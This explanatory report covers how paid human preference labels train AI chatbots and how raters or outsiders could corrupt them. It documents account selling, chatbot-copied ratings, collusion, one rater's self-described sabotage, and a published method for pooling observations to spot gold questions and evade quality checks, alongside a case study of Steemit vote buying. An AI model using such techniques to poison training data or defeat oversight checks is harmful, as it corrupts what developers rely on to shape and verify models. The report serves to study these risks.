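# Collusion and purchased influence in paid human feedback for training AI

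## How paid human judgements become a training signal

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people to judge their systems' answers, then train the systems on those judgements. Usually a person, called a rater, reads two answers to the same prompt and records which is better. This record is called a preference label. AI developers often use another company, called a vendor, to recruit and manage raters.

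Preference labels change what a model later tells its users, so people other than the developer have a stake in them. Raters can gain by faking the work, alone or together, and press reports already describe fraud by contractors. An outsider with a product or cause to promote could also gain by paying raters to bias their labels. How much harm either does depends on how the labels are processed and used in training, since some steps dilute a bad label and others amplify it.

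Developers use preference labels in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a separate model, called a reward model, to score answers to prompts, with higher scores for the answers raters preferred. The chatbot then writes many answers, and training shifts it towards the ones with high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot directly on the preference labels, without a reward model.

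### One judgement from start to finish

Suppose a user asks which laptop a student on a tight budget should buy. The developer's model writes answer A, which compares three laptops, and answer B, which confidently recommends a single brand. A rater then chooses between them. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the chip company NVIDIA asked raters to pick one of six grades, from "A much better" to "B much better", and to justify the choice in 10 to 50 words. Raters could search the web but could not use a chatbot.

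Some developers collect more judgements per sitting. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt (Ouyang et al., 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, so one rater can add up to 36 preference labels to the training data in one sitting.

The vendor then checks the label with software, a human reviewer or both. If several raters judged the same pair, someone has to merge their answers. NVIDIA collected three to five labels per pair and kept the three closest. It discarded the pair if those three lay more than two points apart, and otherwise averaged them. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic dropped labels that expressed only the weakest preference and weighted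 the rest equally.

Next comes the reward model. Most developers connect labels to scores through the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. If the two answers have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If r_A = 2 and r_B = 1, the gap is 1 and the probability that a rater chooses A is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 0.73, so the formula predicts that 73 out of 100 raters will choose A. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 7 and 6 would also give 73%.

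Training adjusts the scores to make the labels that raters gave more probable. It minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to each rater's choice, so a label has more influence when the formula gave it a low probability. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, one more label for A contributes a gradient of 0.27 towards widening the gap, while a label for B contributes 0.73 towards narrowing it. The unexpected label has this larger effect whether it came from an observant rater or a dishonest one.

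The last step trains the chatbot itself. Ouyang and colleagues ran 256,000 rounds in which the chatbot wrote an answer and the reward model scored it, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. A team of about 40 contractors had ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the reward model had learned from those rankings. The contractors' habits therefore shaped the scores of 256,000 answers that none of them had rated.

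*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to aim at the same optimum without a separate reward model. DPO scores an answer by how much more likely the model in training is to write it than the starting copy was. It puts that score into the Bradley–Terry formula, so each label makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The effect is strongest where the model currently ranks the two in the wrong order. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) describes DPO as the foundation of modern preference training. For Llama 3, Meta trained a reward model on all the available preference data and used the newest batches for DPO, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). A bad label affects the chatbot more directly in DPO, because there is no separate reward model for the developer to test before the chatbot changes.

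### Who hires whom, and for how much

NVIDIA used two vendors for its 40,000 comparisons, Scale AI for general, scientific and coding tasks and Translated for other languages. Together they supplied more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. The rating work was far more concentrated in Anthropic's 2022 project. Bai and colleagues recruited raters through the freelance marketplaces Mechanical Turk and Upwork, and found that roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of their data.

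Developers have since disclosed less about their raters. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documentation of six model families and found that OpenAI described its raters in some detail for InstructGPT but added nothing from GPT-4 onwards. Anthropic still uses workers from "data work platforms" for preference selection, according to an excerpt from its Claude Opus 4.8 system card in the policy archive ConductAtlas. Most other public information comes from journalists. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, Cox (2026) used leaked documents to describe hundreds of OpenAI contractors who read real ChatGPT prompts, summarise what the user wanted, then rate and critique a set of generated replies.

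The vendor Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature on data workers. One of them, under the pseudonym Katya, joined a chat channel where several hundred people were writing prompts, ideal answers and detailed grading criteria. Other workers then reviewed what they wrote. Managers called the developer only "the client". Written criteria are a growing share of the work, and a slanted criterion could do more damage than a slanted label because a developer can apply it to any number of answers.

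Reviewers and raters may work for different firms. The American union CWA describes technology companies subcontracting data work through long chains of suppliers and platforms, which makes it hard to tell who is responsible for a given label.

Advertised pay for AI training work is higher than the pennies per click once associated with it. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, the front page of a job board that earns referral fees, listed 4,968 open roles on 5 December 2026, with a median of $50 an hour. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports the top end. Rates vary widely even for similar work. In AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, the best-paying platform in the typical category open to US residents offered 4.35 times the rate of the worst-paying. These are advertised rates, and raters may take home less. Scale AI also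 adjusts pay for the local cost of living, so the same task can pay more in one country than in another.

How workers are paid matters as well as how much. Workers paid per task can earn more by working faster, and workers paid by the hour can earn more by logging more time. Bai and colleagues found it easier to get very high-quality work from people on hourly pay, but Mechanical Turk workers, whom requesters usually pay per task, produced data much faster.

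### Three checks, and how often honest raters agree

A gold question is a task with a known answer that the vendor mixes in with the real ones. An agreement check compares a rater's labels with those of other raters, or of the developer's own researchers, on the same items. In human review, a more senior person reads a sample of the work. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes expert review as the check the industry relies on most. It also explains that all three checks are harder to apply to preferences, which usually have no true label because two careful people can legitimately prefer different answers. A gold question about the laptop prompt would work only if one answer were clearly defective.

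Much therefore depends on how often raters agree, which is less often than one might expect. Two raters choosing between two answers at random would agree half the time. The agreement rates below come from Ouyang and colleagues, Bai and colleagues, *Safe RLHF* (2023), *TaP* (2025), and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon and colleagues, 2020), which reports an OpenAI experiment.

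| Source | Who agreed with whom | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with each other | 73% ± 4 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Raters with researchers | 77% ± 2 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Screened raters with each other | 72.6% ± 1.5 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Unscreened raters with each other | 77.3% ± 1.3 |
| Bai and colleagues | Raters with researchers | about 63% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Raters with each other, one overall verdict | 61.65% |
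| *Safe RLHF* | The same, helpfulness alone | 69.00% |
| *Safe RLHF* | The same, safety alone | 66.53% |
| *TaP* | Raters with each other, ties allowed | nearly 80% |

The tasks differ, so small gaps between rows mean little. Still, OpenAI had screened its training raters partly for agreement with its researchers, using a soft cutoff of 75%, and the unscreened group agreed with each other slightly more. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) interprets that kind of screening as a sign that the developer wanted raters to stand in for its own preferences, in which case the check measures how well raters match those preferences. Anthropic's researchers spot-checked how well people wrote, on the theory that good writers would judge well, and did not screen for agreement.

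Much of the disagreement has innocent causes. Raters did not write the prompts and have to guess what the user meant. They also weigh qualities differently, which is probably why agreement in *Safe RLHF* rose when raters judged helpfulness and safety separately. Comparisons are also harder when the answers are close in quality. In the OpenAI summary experiment, researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80% on the easiest. Close comparisons become more common as models improve. Meta gathered over a million comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 weekly batches, and *Llama 2* (2023) shows that the share of "negligibly better or unsure" verdicts rose from batch to batch.

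The vendor's house style also affects the ratings. NVIDIA's raters at Scale AI tended to give firm verdicts, while those at Translated tended to hedge, though easier prompts may explain part of the difference.

Published agreement figures can make the data look more consistent than it is. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, but they calculated it after removing outlying labels and contested pairs. Kappa measures agreement after discounting chance, and its maximum is 1. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found kappas of 0.268 and 0.389 on two datasets without such filtering.

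### Four kinds of misconduct

If two honest raters agree on a two-way choice 73% of the time, their ordinary disagreement hides some kinds of cheating almost completely and others much less.

Raters who shirk answer with little effort to save time, and have no interest in which answer wins. Liu and colleagues model shirking as flipping a coin on some share of the items. A rater who flips a coin on every item agrees with honest colleagues 50% of the time and is easy to spot. One who does so on half the items agrees 61.5% of the time, close to the 63% that Anthropic measured for a workforce not accused of any misconduct. Shirkers may also choose by a feature they can see without doing the task, such as which answer is longer, which biases the labels in a consistent direction instead of adding random noise.

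In collusion, raters coordinate their reports to earn more or to pass checks. They gain as a group, and the content of the reports hardly matters to them. Payment rules that compare raters' reports can make this coordination directly profitable. Colluding raters show unusually high agreement with each other and ordinary or poor agreement with everyone else. High agreement within a group is weak evidence of collusion on its own, because honest discussion can also produce it. OpenAI's researchers reached about 95% agreement on summaries they had discussed honestly with each other.

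In purchased influence, an outsider who wants to change a model pays raters, or pays for their accounts, to push labels in a chosen direction. These raters have good reason to work well on all other items. If the buyer cares about 2% of the items and a rater reverses their honest judgement on all of them, overall agreement falls from 73% to about 72%, which is within the error margin of most of the figures above. Evidence would have to come from the targeted items, for instance if the rater's answers to every laptop question favoured one brand. A rater who pushes a personal cause without being paid by an outsider leaves the same pattern.

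Sabotage is deliberate mislabelling to harm the model, motivated by a grudge or conviction rather than money. A rater who reverses every judgement agrees with honest colleagues only 27% of the time, well below chance, and so stands out more than one who answers at random. But a saboteur who reverses only selected judgements looks just like a rater bribed to do the same.

### Where money or coordination can enter

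Colluders can first gain influence at recruitment, since whoever controls an approved account controls its labels. Long supplier chains make this easier because each firm relies on the identity checks of the firm below it. The next opportunity is the choice of task. OpenAI's contractors pick tasks from a dashboard, and if they can also choose by subject, a group could concentrate on the items it cares about. A buyer gets less influence for the money when raters, like Katya, do not know whose model they are training.

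Channels set up for good reasons also put raters in touch with one another. Ouyang and colleagues answered questions in a shared chat room, and Scale AI runs community discussion channels. Reviewers are also a target. There are fewer of them than raters, and they have more power because one reviewer can approve many people's work.

Merging labels is a strong defence in a large, well-mixed pool. Under NVIDIA's rule, three coordinated raters out of five would decide a pair outright. The rule would discard the two honest labels as outliers, and the pair would be recorded as having perfect agreement. But the three would first have to be assigned the same pair. If 1% of the 6,400 raters colluded, everyone did equal work and the vendor assigned five raters to each pair at random, at least three colluders would be assigned to about one pair in 100,000, so probably to none of the 40,000.

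Real pools of raters are less well mixed. The Dutch-language portion of NVIDIA's data has only about 190 pairs, and the number of people qualified to rate them must be much smaller than 6,400. Anthropic's 2022 project didn't have the protection of a large, well-mixed pool. If its 20 most active workers contributed equal amounts, any five of them produced a fifth of the data.

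## Account selling, AI-written answers and coordination in paid rating work

Merging several raters' labels protects a developer only if the labels come from different people who judged independently. Reporters have found people working on accounts registered to somebody else, a man who claimed to run dozens of accounts, and raters who had a chatbot do the work. Almost everything they have documented is fraud for pay. Their sources are undercover chats, leaked vendor files and anonymous contractors, which provide good evidence that these practices exist but are a poor guide to how common they are.

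### The trade in verified accounts

Scale AI's platform Outlier recruits raters worldwide, and pay depends on location, so an account registered in Canada can earn much more than one registered in India. To open an account, a rater submits a name, address, phone number, identity document and tax details. Buyers pay for accounts that have already been approved and are "ready to task".

Reporters working with AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, joined Facebook and WhatsApp groups under false names for *Scams and Shadow Workers*. They found two kinds of deal in this market. In one, a worker in a low-wage country buys an account from a high-wage country outright. In the other, the account's owner keeps it, hires a hidden worker (called a "tasker" in the groups) and splits the pay.

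The reporters first posed as "Bartolome", a resident of Spain. "Felix", who had a Kenyan phone number, wanted Bartolome's identity details to open an Outlier account. He began the registration, but the reporters stopped when Outlier requested a photo ID. Felix said he got ten such accounts a day. The WhatsApp group where he found Bartolome had about 1,000 members.

Bartolome then tried to buy an account. "Rehan" wanted $70 for one that he said paid $35 an hour. The reporters sent the $70 and then another $30 for an add-on, but Rehan then asked for $50 more. They gave up and never received the account.

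For a second test they posed as "Tudor", a Romanian who advertised on Facebook, offering 40% of the earnings to someone who would do Outlier tasks for him. Six people from Kenya talked to him. One of them, "Victor", said the Canadian owner of an account he worked on gave him half. On an account earning $35 an hour, Tudor's terms would have left $14 for the worker and $21 for the account holder. Another contact, in India, offered access to an Indian account for $25, but few people want those because the pay is so low. AlgorithmWatch suggests that Kenyans are so common in this trade because many already knew the work from Remotasks, a sister platform of Outlier that operated on a large scale in Kenya until it left in March 2024.

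The reporters saw offers and screenshots, but never a completed sale. Felix and Rehan were both advertising, so there is little reason to trust their numbers, and Rehan's offer looks like a scam. Some sellers in this market are probably defrauding would-be raters. Two of the Kenyan taskers sent images of foreign accounts they said they had worked on, which is somewhat better evidence.

Business Insider's *AI training is booming*, from late 2025, reports that at least 100 Facebook groups were selling access to real and fake AI training accounts. It names Outlier, Mercor and Surge AI among the companies whose accounts scammers were selling. After the reporters alerted Meta, it removed about 40 "groups and pieces of content". Because that figure combines groups with individual pieces of content, it is unclear how many of the 100 groups remained. Nobody has counted the working accounts that were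 sold.

Internal Scale AI documents are stronger evidence of account selling than the adverts. According to Business Insider, they show that Scale has fought fraudulent and duplicate accounts for years and has barred users in some countries from projects to curb cheating. A vendor would probably not do this if all the accounts for sale were fake. The trade is also older than AI rating. Delivery and ride-hailing drivers rent out accounts too, and Fortune (2025) reported a Facebook post offering an Uber Eats account for as little as $65.

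AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the tasks. A spokesperson gave no direct answer, but the company said that every contributor must pass identity verification before starting work, and that it also monitors behaviour for signs of fraud, investigates suspicious accounts and deactivates them where necessary. Verification at sign-up does little to catch rented accounts, because the owner may be a real person who passed the check honestly, so the vendor has to keep checking who is doing the tasks.

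Raters may object to tracking and biometric checks. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria over Outlier's use of both, according to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026). Scale AI rejected the allegations, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. Regulators have not established any wrongdoing.

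A traded account doesn't necessarily produce bad labels. Victor told the reporters that many people lose their accounts because they submit poor work, so a tasker who wants to keep earning has a reason to be careful. But the developer no longer knows whose judgement it is buying. It may have got Kenyan opinions when it wanted Canadian ones, or several opinions from one person when it wanted opinions from five different people.

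"Mugo", another of the Kenyan contacts, said he managed a team of taskers and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. AlgorithmWatch doubted his claim to be a project lead at Remotasks, so he may have exaggerated the number of accounts too. If he did have 40 accounts and one person decided how they all voted, three of them would almost never be assigned the same pair by chance in a pool the size of NVIDIA's 6,400 raters. But Mugo's accounts were partly for maths, physics and chemistry, and specialist pools are smaller. If only 100 accounts, including his 40, qualified for a subject and the vendor drew five at random for each pair, his accounts would hold a majority on 31% of the pairs.

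### Spam, and raters who pass the work to a chatbot

Raters who are honest about their identity may still cut corners, some for understandable reasons. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, from the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, reports a survey of 160 data workers in the United States. Their median wage was $15 an hour, far below the $50 median in the job adverts described earlier. Some 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they had too little training. More than half of those given an official time estimate for each task felt it was often too short for accurate work. The survey may have attracted people with grievances, but some vendors' pay rules would put even contented workers under the same pressure. According to workers in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, raters on some Outlier projects who overrun the allotted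 time continue at a lower rate and, after a further limit, earn nothing for the task. This gives raters who are running out of time a financial reason to guess quickly rather than answer carefully.

The best-known account of widespread corner-cutting concerns Scale AI's work for Google. *Inc.* magazine obtained internal documents about "Bulba Experts", a programme that was supposed to have specialists train Google's AI systems. According to Landymore's summary of the documents in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, contributors flooded the programme with gibberish, false information and chatbot-generated reasoning between March 2023 and April 2024. Former contractors said that many spammers were still paid and that some came back after Scale caught them.

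One former manager who approved contributors' work recalled that Scale once moved 800 spammers into the team, and that there were too few people to track them down. The volume of bad work overwhelmed the human reviewers, who are supposed to catch what automatic checks miss. The manager also said nobody verified the degrees that clients had asked for.

Scale AI disputes this account. A spokesperson told *Inc.* that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had safeguards to remove spam before anything went to customers. Both sides could be partly right, since a vendor can receive a lot of spam and still filter most of it. The amount of spam that reached Google's models is not public.

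Filtering sometimes removes workers by mistake. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes another leak, which exposed records on thousands of contractors. The records included spreadsheets that labelled some workers as cheating and a list of people the company had banned by mistake. An account's removal is therefore not proof of fraud, and the number of banned accounts is a poor measure of how much fraud there is.

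Scale advised supervisors on the Google project to check entries with ZeroGPT, a program meant to detect text from ChatGPT. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) quotes an internal document that now forbids reviewers on OpenAI projects from using AI detectors, on the grounds that they are unreliable, and instructs them to judge the overall pattern of a person's work instead. Reviewers also may not use AI to translate something or tidy up their own comments, or for any other part of their work.

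Cox spoke to three contractors who work on OpenAI projects, and two said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". A contractor who admitted using AI shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Two of the three worked for Mercor, which told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

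These interviews establish that vendors dismiss people for AI use, but they don't give a rate. Some of the projects have more than 10,000 contractors, so "tons" could mean 1% of them or 10%, and it includes only the people who were caught. Reviewers also have more evidence of AI use when a rater writes a critique, because they can examine its style. If a rater asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and then clicks on that answer, reviewers have no writing to examine.

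A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, told Cox that they wanted to damage the models' training. They said they either chose answers at random, without concentrating, or purposely picked the worst one. They did not mention anyone paying them to sabotage the training, and they wondered how much difference it made, since hundreds of other people were rating too.

That doubt is reasonable in a large pool, but less so where a few people do most of the work, as in Anthropic's 2022 project. The contractor also had a fair chance of going unnoticed, because reversing one judgement in five would lower a rater's agreement with honest colleagues only from 73% to 64%. This is one anonymous person's description of their own conduct, and it is the only case of its kind in this reporting.

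### Raters who copy the same chatbot

AI use undermines quality checks more than ordinary laziness does. Suppose ten raters who have never met each paste the same two answers into the same chatbot and submit its choice. Their labels will match almost every time, differing only when the chatbot's choice varies between runs. They will agree with honest raters only as often as the chatbot does, say 73% of the time. The vendor would see the same pattern if the ten had colluded.

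Agreement checks would then favour the copiers. If a fifth of the pool copies the same chatbot, a copier agrees with a randomly chosen colleague about 78% of the time (0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 73%), compared with 73% for an honest rater. A vendor that gives more work to the raters with the highest agreement would gradually fill its pool with copiers.

Copying also reduces the benefit of collecting several labels for each pair of answers. Suppose one answer in each pair is better, and honest raters pick it 80% of the time and err independently. A majority of five honest raters will be right 94% of the time, because three of them will rarely err on the same pair. If three of the five instead copy a chatbot that is also right 80% of the time, the chatbot's choice always wins, and the majority is right only 80% of the time. The error rate more than triples, from 6% to 20%, although no individual rater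 has become less accurate.

The chatbot's errors may also be biased in one direction. If it rates long answers too highly, for example, the reward model will learn from ratings that appear to show several people independently preferring long answers.

A vendor can infer from a tight cluster of matching labels that the raters share a source, but not what the source is. It could be a chatbot, one person with many accounts, an honest discussion or a paid conspiracy. To tell these apart, the vendor needs evidence beyond the labels, such as when and where each account was used.

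### How many workers know each other

People can coordinate deliberately only if they are in contact, and the best measurements of such contact among online workers are about a decade old. They come mostly from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small tasks such as labelling images and filling in surveys.

In *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network* (2016), Gray, Suri and colleagues challenged the common assumption that crowd workers are independent. The team spent about 19 months in India, interviewed more than 100 workers, and used surveys and data from four platforms. Workers helped one another open accounts and collect their pay, shared tips about good tasks and bad employers, and did some work together. Most of this collaboration made up for shortcomings of the platforms and was not cheating. But when two people do a task together and submit it separately, an agreement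 check counts their shared opinion as two independent ones.

Yin, Gray and colleagues (2016), in *The Communication Network Within the Crowd*, tried to map all contacts between workers on Mechanical Turk. In August and September 2015 they posted a task, open to every worker, that paid $1 for about ten minutes. Each participant invented a nickname and could record a link with another worker only by entering that worker's nickname, which they would normally know only if the two had been in touch. Links earned no extra pay, so participants had no financial reason to make them up.

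The task was completed by 10,354 people, close to the whole active workforce by estimates of the time. Of these, 1,389 (13.4%) had at least one link to another worker. Half of the linked workers had two links or fewer, while the best-connected had 321. Chains of contacts joined 994 people into one network, and the next largest network had 49 members. The true numbers are probably higher, because workers could leave contacts out.

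Most workers reported no contact with other workers, but most of those who did belonged to the same network. Online forums were an important meeting place. People also tended to talk to others in the same country who liked the same kinds of task. Because vendors match raters to tasks by language and subject, friends are more likely to end up rating the same pair, which weakens the protection of random assignment.

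The large network made up 9.6% of the workers in the study. If a coalition held that share of a rating pool and the vendor assigned five raters to each pair at random, it would have a majority on about 0.8% of pairs, or roughly 300 of NVIDIA's 40,000. That is hundreds of times as many as the 1% coalition in the earlier example would control, because the number of pairs a coalition controls grows roughly with the cube of its share. The network's 994 workers were not a coalition, however. Many knew only one or two of the others, and Yin and colleagues did not study cheating.

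Current raters may have more or less contact than this. The sociologist Milagros Miceli told AlgorithmWatch that data workers don't know each other, except perhaps through Facebook groups, and Outlier has its workers sign confidentiality agreements. But contractors on OpenAI projects share Slack channels where, according to Cox, they post suspicious work and ask each other whether it is AI-generated. The WhatsApp group where Felix was recruiting had about as many members as the largest network on Mechanical Turk.

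### Pooling what raters see to recognise gold questions

Workers who are in contact can defeat an agreement check by settling on their answers in advance. Gold questions are ones the vendor already knows the right answer to, but Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, showed that a group can often work out which questions are gold.

Gold questions are vulnerable to collusion because they are expensive. An expert has to write each question and its answer, and the vendor then pays raters for answers that add nothing to the data. Gold sets are therefore small, and the same questions go to many raters. The platform shows each rater a given gold question only once, so a rater working alone never notices the repetition, but several raters who compare notes will notice that some questions keep coming up.

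An example with invented numbers shows how few raters need to cooperate to identify most of the gold questions. Suppose 200 raters each answer 45 ordinary questions and 5 gold ones, drawn from pools of 3,000 ordinary questions and 20 gold ones. Each ordinary question goes to three raters, while each gold question goes to 50 on average. If 20 of the raters compare the questions they have seen and flag as gold any that at least three of them received, they will correctly flag about 18 of the 20 gold questions and wrongly flag about 3 of the 3,000 ordinary ones.

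Checco and colleagues built a working system on this principle. A browser plug-in sends a shared server a coded record of the tasks each group member sees. The server counts near-identical tasks together, so a vendor gains little by varying the details of gold questions generated from a template. It then tests whether the counts fall into two groups, rare questions and frequent ones. If they do, it shows members how likely each question is to be gold.

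The researchers validated the system on data from a commercial crowdsourcing platform and observed how workers behaved with access to it. The workers spent more time on the questions marked as gold but didn't neglect the others, so the overall quality of their work rose. This result is encouraging for workers who want to earn their pay and avoid rejection, but it doesn't apply to someone with a reason to slant labels, who could use the same knowledge to answer honestly where the vendor was checking and dishonestly elsewhere.

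The paper also describes a demonstration by researchers and gives no evidence that workers have done this on their own. The researchers sympathise with the workers. They present the system partly as a way to shift power away from the companies that set the tasks, and argue that quality control should be based on trust instead of surveillance.

A vendor can make the attack harder by using each gold question less often, but it then has to pay for more of them. In the example above, each gold question could go to only three raters if it were to blend in with the rest, so the vendor would need more than 300 gold questions instead of 20. Checco and colleagues had in mind small tasks with objective answers, whereas preference tasks are larger and more subjective. A gold pair needs one clearly defective answer, so an alert rater may recognise it without help from a group.

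### Fraud for pay and influence for sale

As of early December 2026, no public report appears to document an outsider paying raters, or buying their accounts, to push preference labels in a chosen direction. In the cases reporters have described, people who buy accounts want higher wages, people who sell them want a fee or a share, and raters who submit spam or a chatbot's work want to be paid for less effort. The saboteur who spoke to Cox wanted to change the models, but acted alone and without payment.

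This absence is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Reporters could find the account trade because sellers advertise to strangers, whereas someone bribing raters would have good reason to approach them privately. Vendors and developers who discovered such a scheme would have little reason to publicise it. Overall agreement rates among raters would probably not reveal it either. Someone who wanted influence could also try to buy accounts from the same sellers, though Bartolome's lost $100 suggests that those sellers are unreliable.

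Buyers of slanted labels also face obstacles. Outlier's raters mostly don't know who the client is, because the platform uses code names such as "Cabbage Patch", according to AlgorithmWatch. A buyer might therefore influence the wrong company's chatbot, or be unable to tell whether the labels had any effect. Buyers had neither problem on the social platform Steemit, where sales of votes on posts were publicly recorded.

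## How votes were bought and sold on Steemit

Steemit is a blogging site that opened in 2016 and pays its users in cryptocurrency for writing posts and voting on them. The votes decide which posts reach the front page and how much their authors earn. Voters, like raters, are supposed to choose on merit, but some sold their votes. The site keeps its data on a public blockchain called Steem, so anyone can look up which author paid which voter and how the voter then voted, whereas paid rating work leaves no such public record.

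Steemit uses stake-weighted votes, which count in proportion to the tokens the voter holds or borrows. Mugo, who said Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, would have gained nothing from fake accounts on Steemit, because splitting one holding among 40 accounts leaves its total weight unchanged. But stake-weighting also lets anyone with enough money buy influence, and those who have influence can rent it out.

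### How a vote turned into money

The rules below come from *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms* (Li and Palanisamy, 2019), which reconstructed the details of Steemit's reward system from the source code because Steemit apparently never published them in full. The paper's data end in August 2018.

A user gained voting weight by locking up STEEM, the site's main token. The user got the tokens back in thirteen equal weekly instalments. A user could also lend this voting weight to another account while still owning the tokens.

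Each account had a store of voting power that started at 100%. A full-strength vote used about 2% of it, and 20% came back each day, so an account could keep casting about ten full-strength votes a day. Leaving out a tiny constant, the weight of one vote was

weight = stake × voting power × chosen strength / 50

where the stake includes borrowed voting weight and excludes any that the holder has lent out.

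In August 2018 the blockchain created about 53,800 STEEM a day to reward posts, worth roughly $134,500 at the exchange rate Li and Palanisamy used. Each post collected votes for seven days and then received a share of this pool according to their total weight. The pool did not grow when people voted more, so a bought vote took money from every other post. The author received 75% of a post's payout and its voters shared the other 25%. One voter's part of that was

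reward = 0.25 × R × (√(B + v) − √B) / √T × min(t / 30, 1)

Here R is the post's payout, v is the weight of this vote, B is the weight of the votes cast before it, T is the total weight after seven days, and t is the number of minutes between the post and the vote.

The square roots give early voters a larger share. Suppose four equal votes, all cast after the first half hour, bring a post $40. The voters share $10, of which the first gets $5.00 and the others get, in order, $2.07, $1.59 and $1.34. A voter therefore earned most by guessing early what others would vote for, which isn't quite the same as judging whether a post was good.

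The last factor in the formula is a penalty for voting too early. Someone who voted one minute after publication received a thirtieth of the reward, and the author received the rest. Li and Palanisamy found a burst of voting weight six seconds after posts appeared, when nobody could have read them, and another at 1,803 seconds, just after the penalty ended.

This penalty had a loophole for authors who voted for themselves right away. According to *Hardfork 20 (“Velocity”) development update*, they kept the full value of their own vote and also took a portion of the rewards of people who voted later. In that 2018 upgrade, Steemit cut the penalty period to 15 minutes and stopped paying the forfeited money to authors.

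### What a seller could earn

If a holder casts the only vote on a post and that vote adds $10 to the payout, the author gets $7.50 and the holder gets $2.50. The author could pay the holder up to $7.50 for the vote without losing money. With the $2.50 share, a holder who sells the vote can therefore collect as much as $10, four times the income from voting honestly.

Actual prices varied around that limit. An author who paid $6 would profit by $1.50, and the seller would end up with $8.50. An author who mainly wanted to reach the front page might pay more than $7.50 and treat the loss as an advertising cost. Holders could also collect the full $10 by voting for their own posts, but they had to write the posts first.

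Automated accounts called bid bots turned vote buying into a routine service. An author sent the bot tokens, with a link to a post in the payment's memo field, and the bot voted for the post. Both the payment and the vote were public, so a bot that took payment without voting would soon have lost its customers. "Bartolome" had no such protection and lost $100 to a supposed seller of Outlier accounts.

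A bot needed a large stake to sell votes worth buying. Large holders lent bots their voting weight in return for periodic rent. If a bot collected $10 for a vote and passed $6 to the lender, the lender earned more than twice the $2.50 from voting honestly, without having to read any posts.

Holders who voted honestly earned less than those who sold their votes, and because the blockchain paid rewards in newly created tokens, their share of the total shrank. One stakeholder, commenting under Steemit's *HF21 Addition* in 2019, recalled that the site had once split payouts equally between authors and voters, and that vote bots took off after the authors' share rose to 75%. People who chose posts by hand "pretty much gave up in disgust", because they could either lend their stake to the bots or watch it erode. This is one person's recollection, but it is plausible, since such a change would halve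 the voters' share of payouts.

### The size of the market

Li and Palanisamy collected 539,817,204 operations by 1,120,166 users, from March 2016 to August 2018. To find vote sales, they searched for transfers whose memo contained only a link to a recent post by the sender, then checked whether the recipient had voted for that post within seven days of its publication. Of 18,172,530 transfers, 27.69% had such a memo, and 16.17% (2,939,051) also had a matching vote.

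The 16.17% figure is a share of payments, not of votes. Users cast more than 21 million votes in August 2018, so bought votes were a small minority by number. They mattered because bots with borrowed stakes cast votes that carried much more weight than those of ordinary users.

The method misses sales in which the author paid in another cryptocurrency, as Li and Palanisamy point out, or wrote something else in the memo. It could also count a gift followed by a grateful vote as a sale. But gratitude can't explain the busiest account, which made 113,068 such trades and earned nearly $1 million, a little under $9 per trade. Many of the suspected accounts also had words like "boost", "promote" or "upvote" in their names.

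The largest lender earned more than the largest seller, making over $1.5 million by lending voting weight to suspected bots. Li and Palanisamy link the same user to the top-ranked "witness", one of 21 accounts that run the blockchain. Holders elect the witnesses by stake-weighted vote, and a large majority of the witnesses must approve any change to the rules. People who profited from the vote market therefore had a say in whether to reform it.

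In *STEEM's Bidbot Business Income Analysis 2018 YTD* (2018), the Steemit user paulag estimated how much of the reward money vote sellers took. Paulag added up the payments that about 90 known bots received and the rewards they earned as voters between 1 January and 15 October 2018. The total was about 19.5% of everything the reward pool paid out, which would be about 10,500 STEEM a day at the pool's size in August.

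The bots earned 26.2% of all voters' rewards, which suggests that they cast roughly a quarter of the vote weight in use, although the timing of votes also affects those rewards. Authors paid bots the equivalent of about 19% of their own rewards. Paulag assumed that authors made these payments out of their rewards, but some probably bought tokens elsewhere, and the count used fixed exchange rates. The percentages are therefore approximate, but they measure the market's economic importance better than the number of transfers does.

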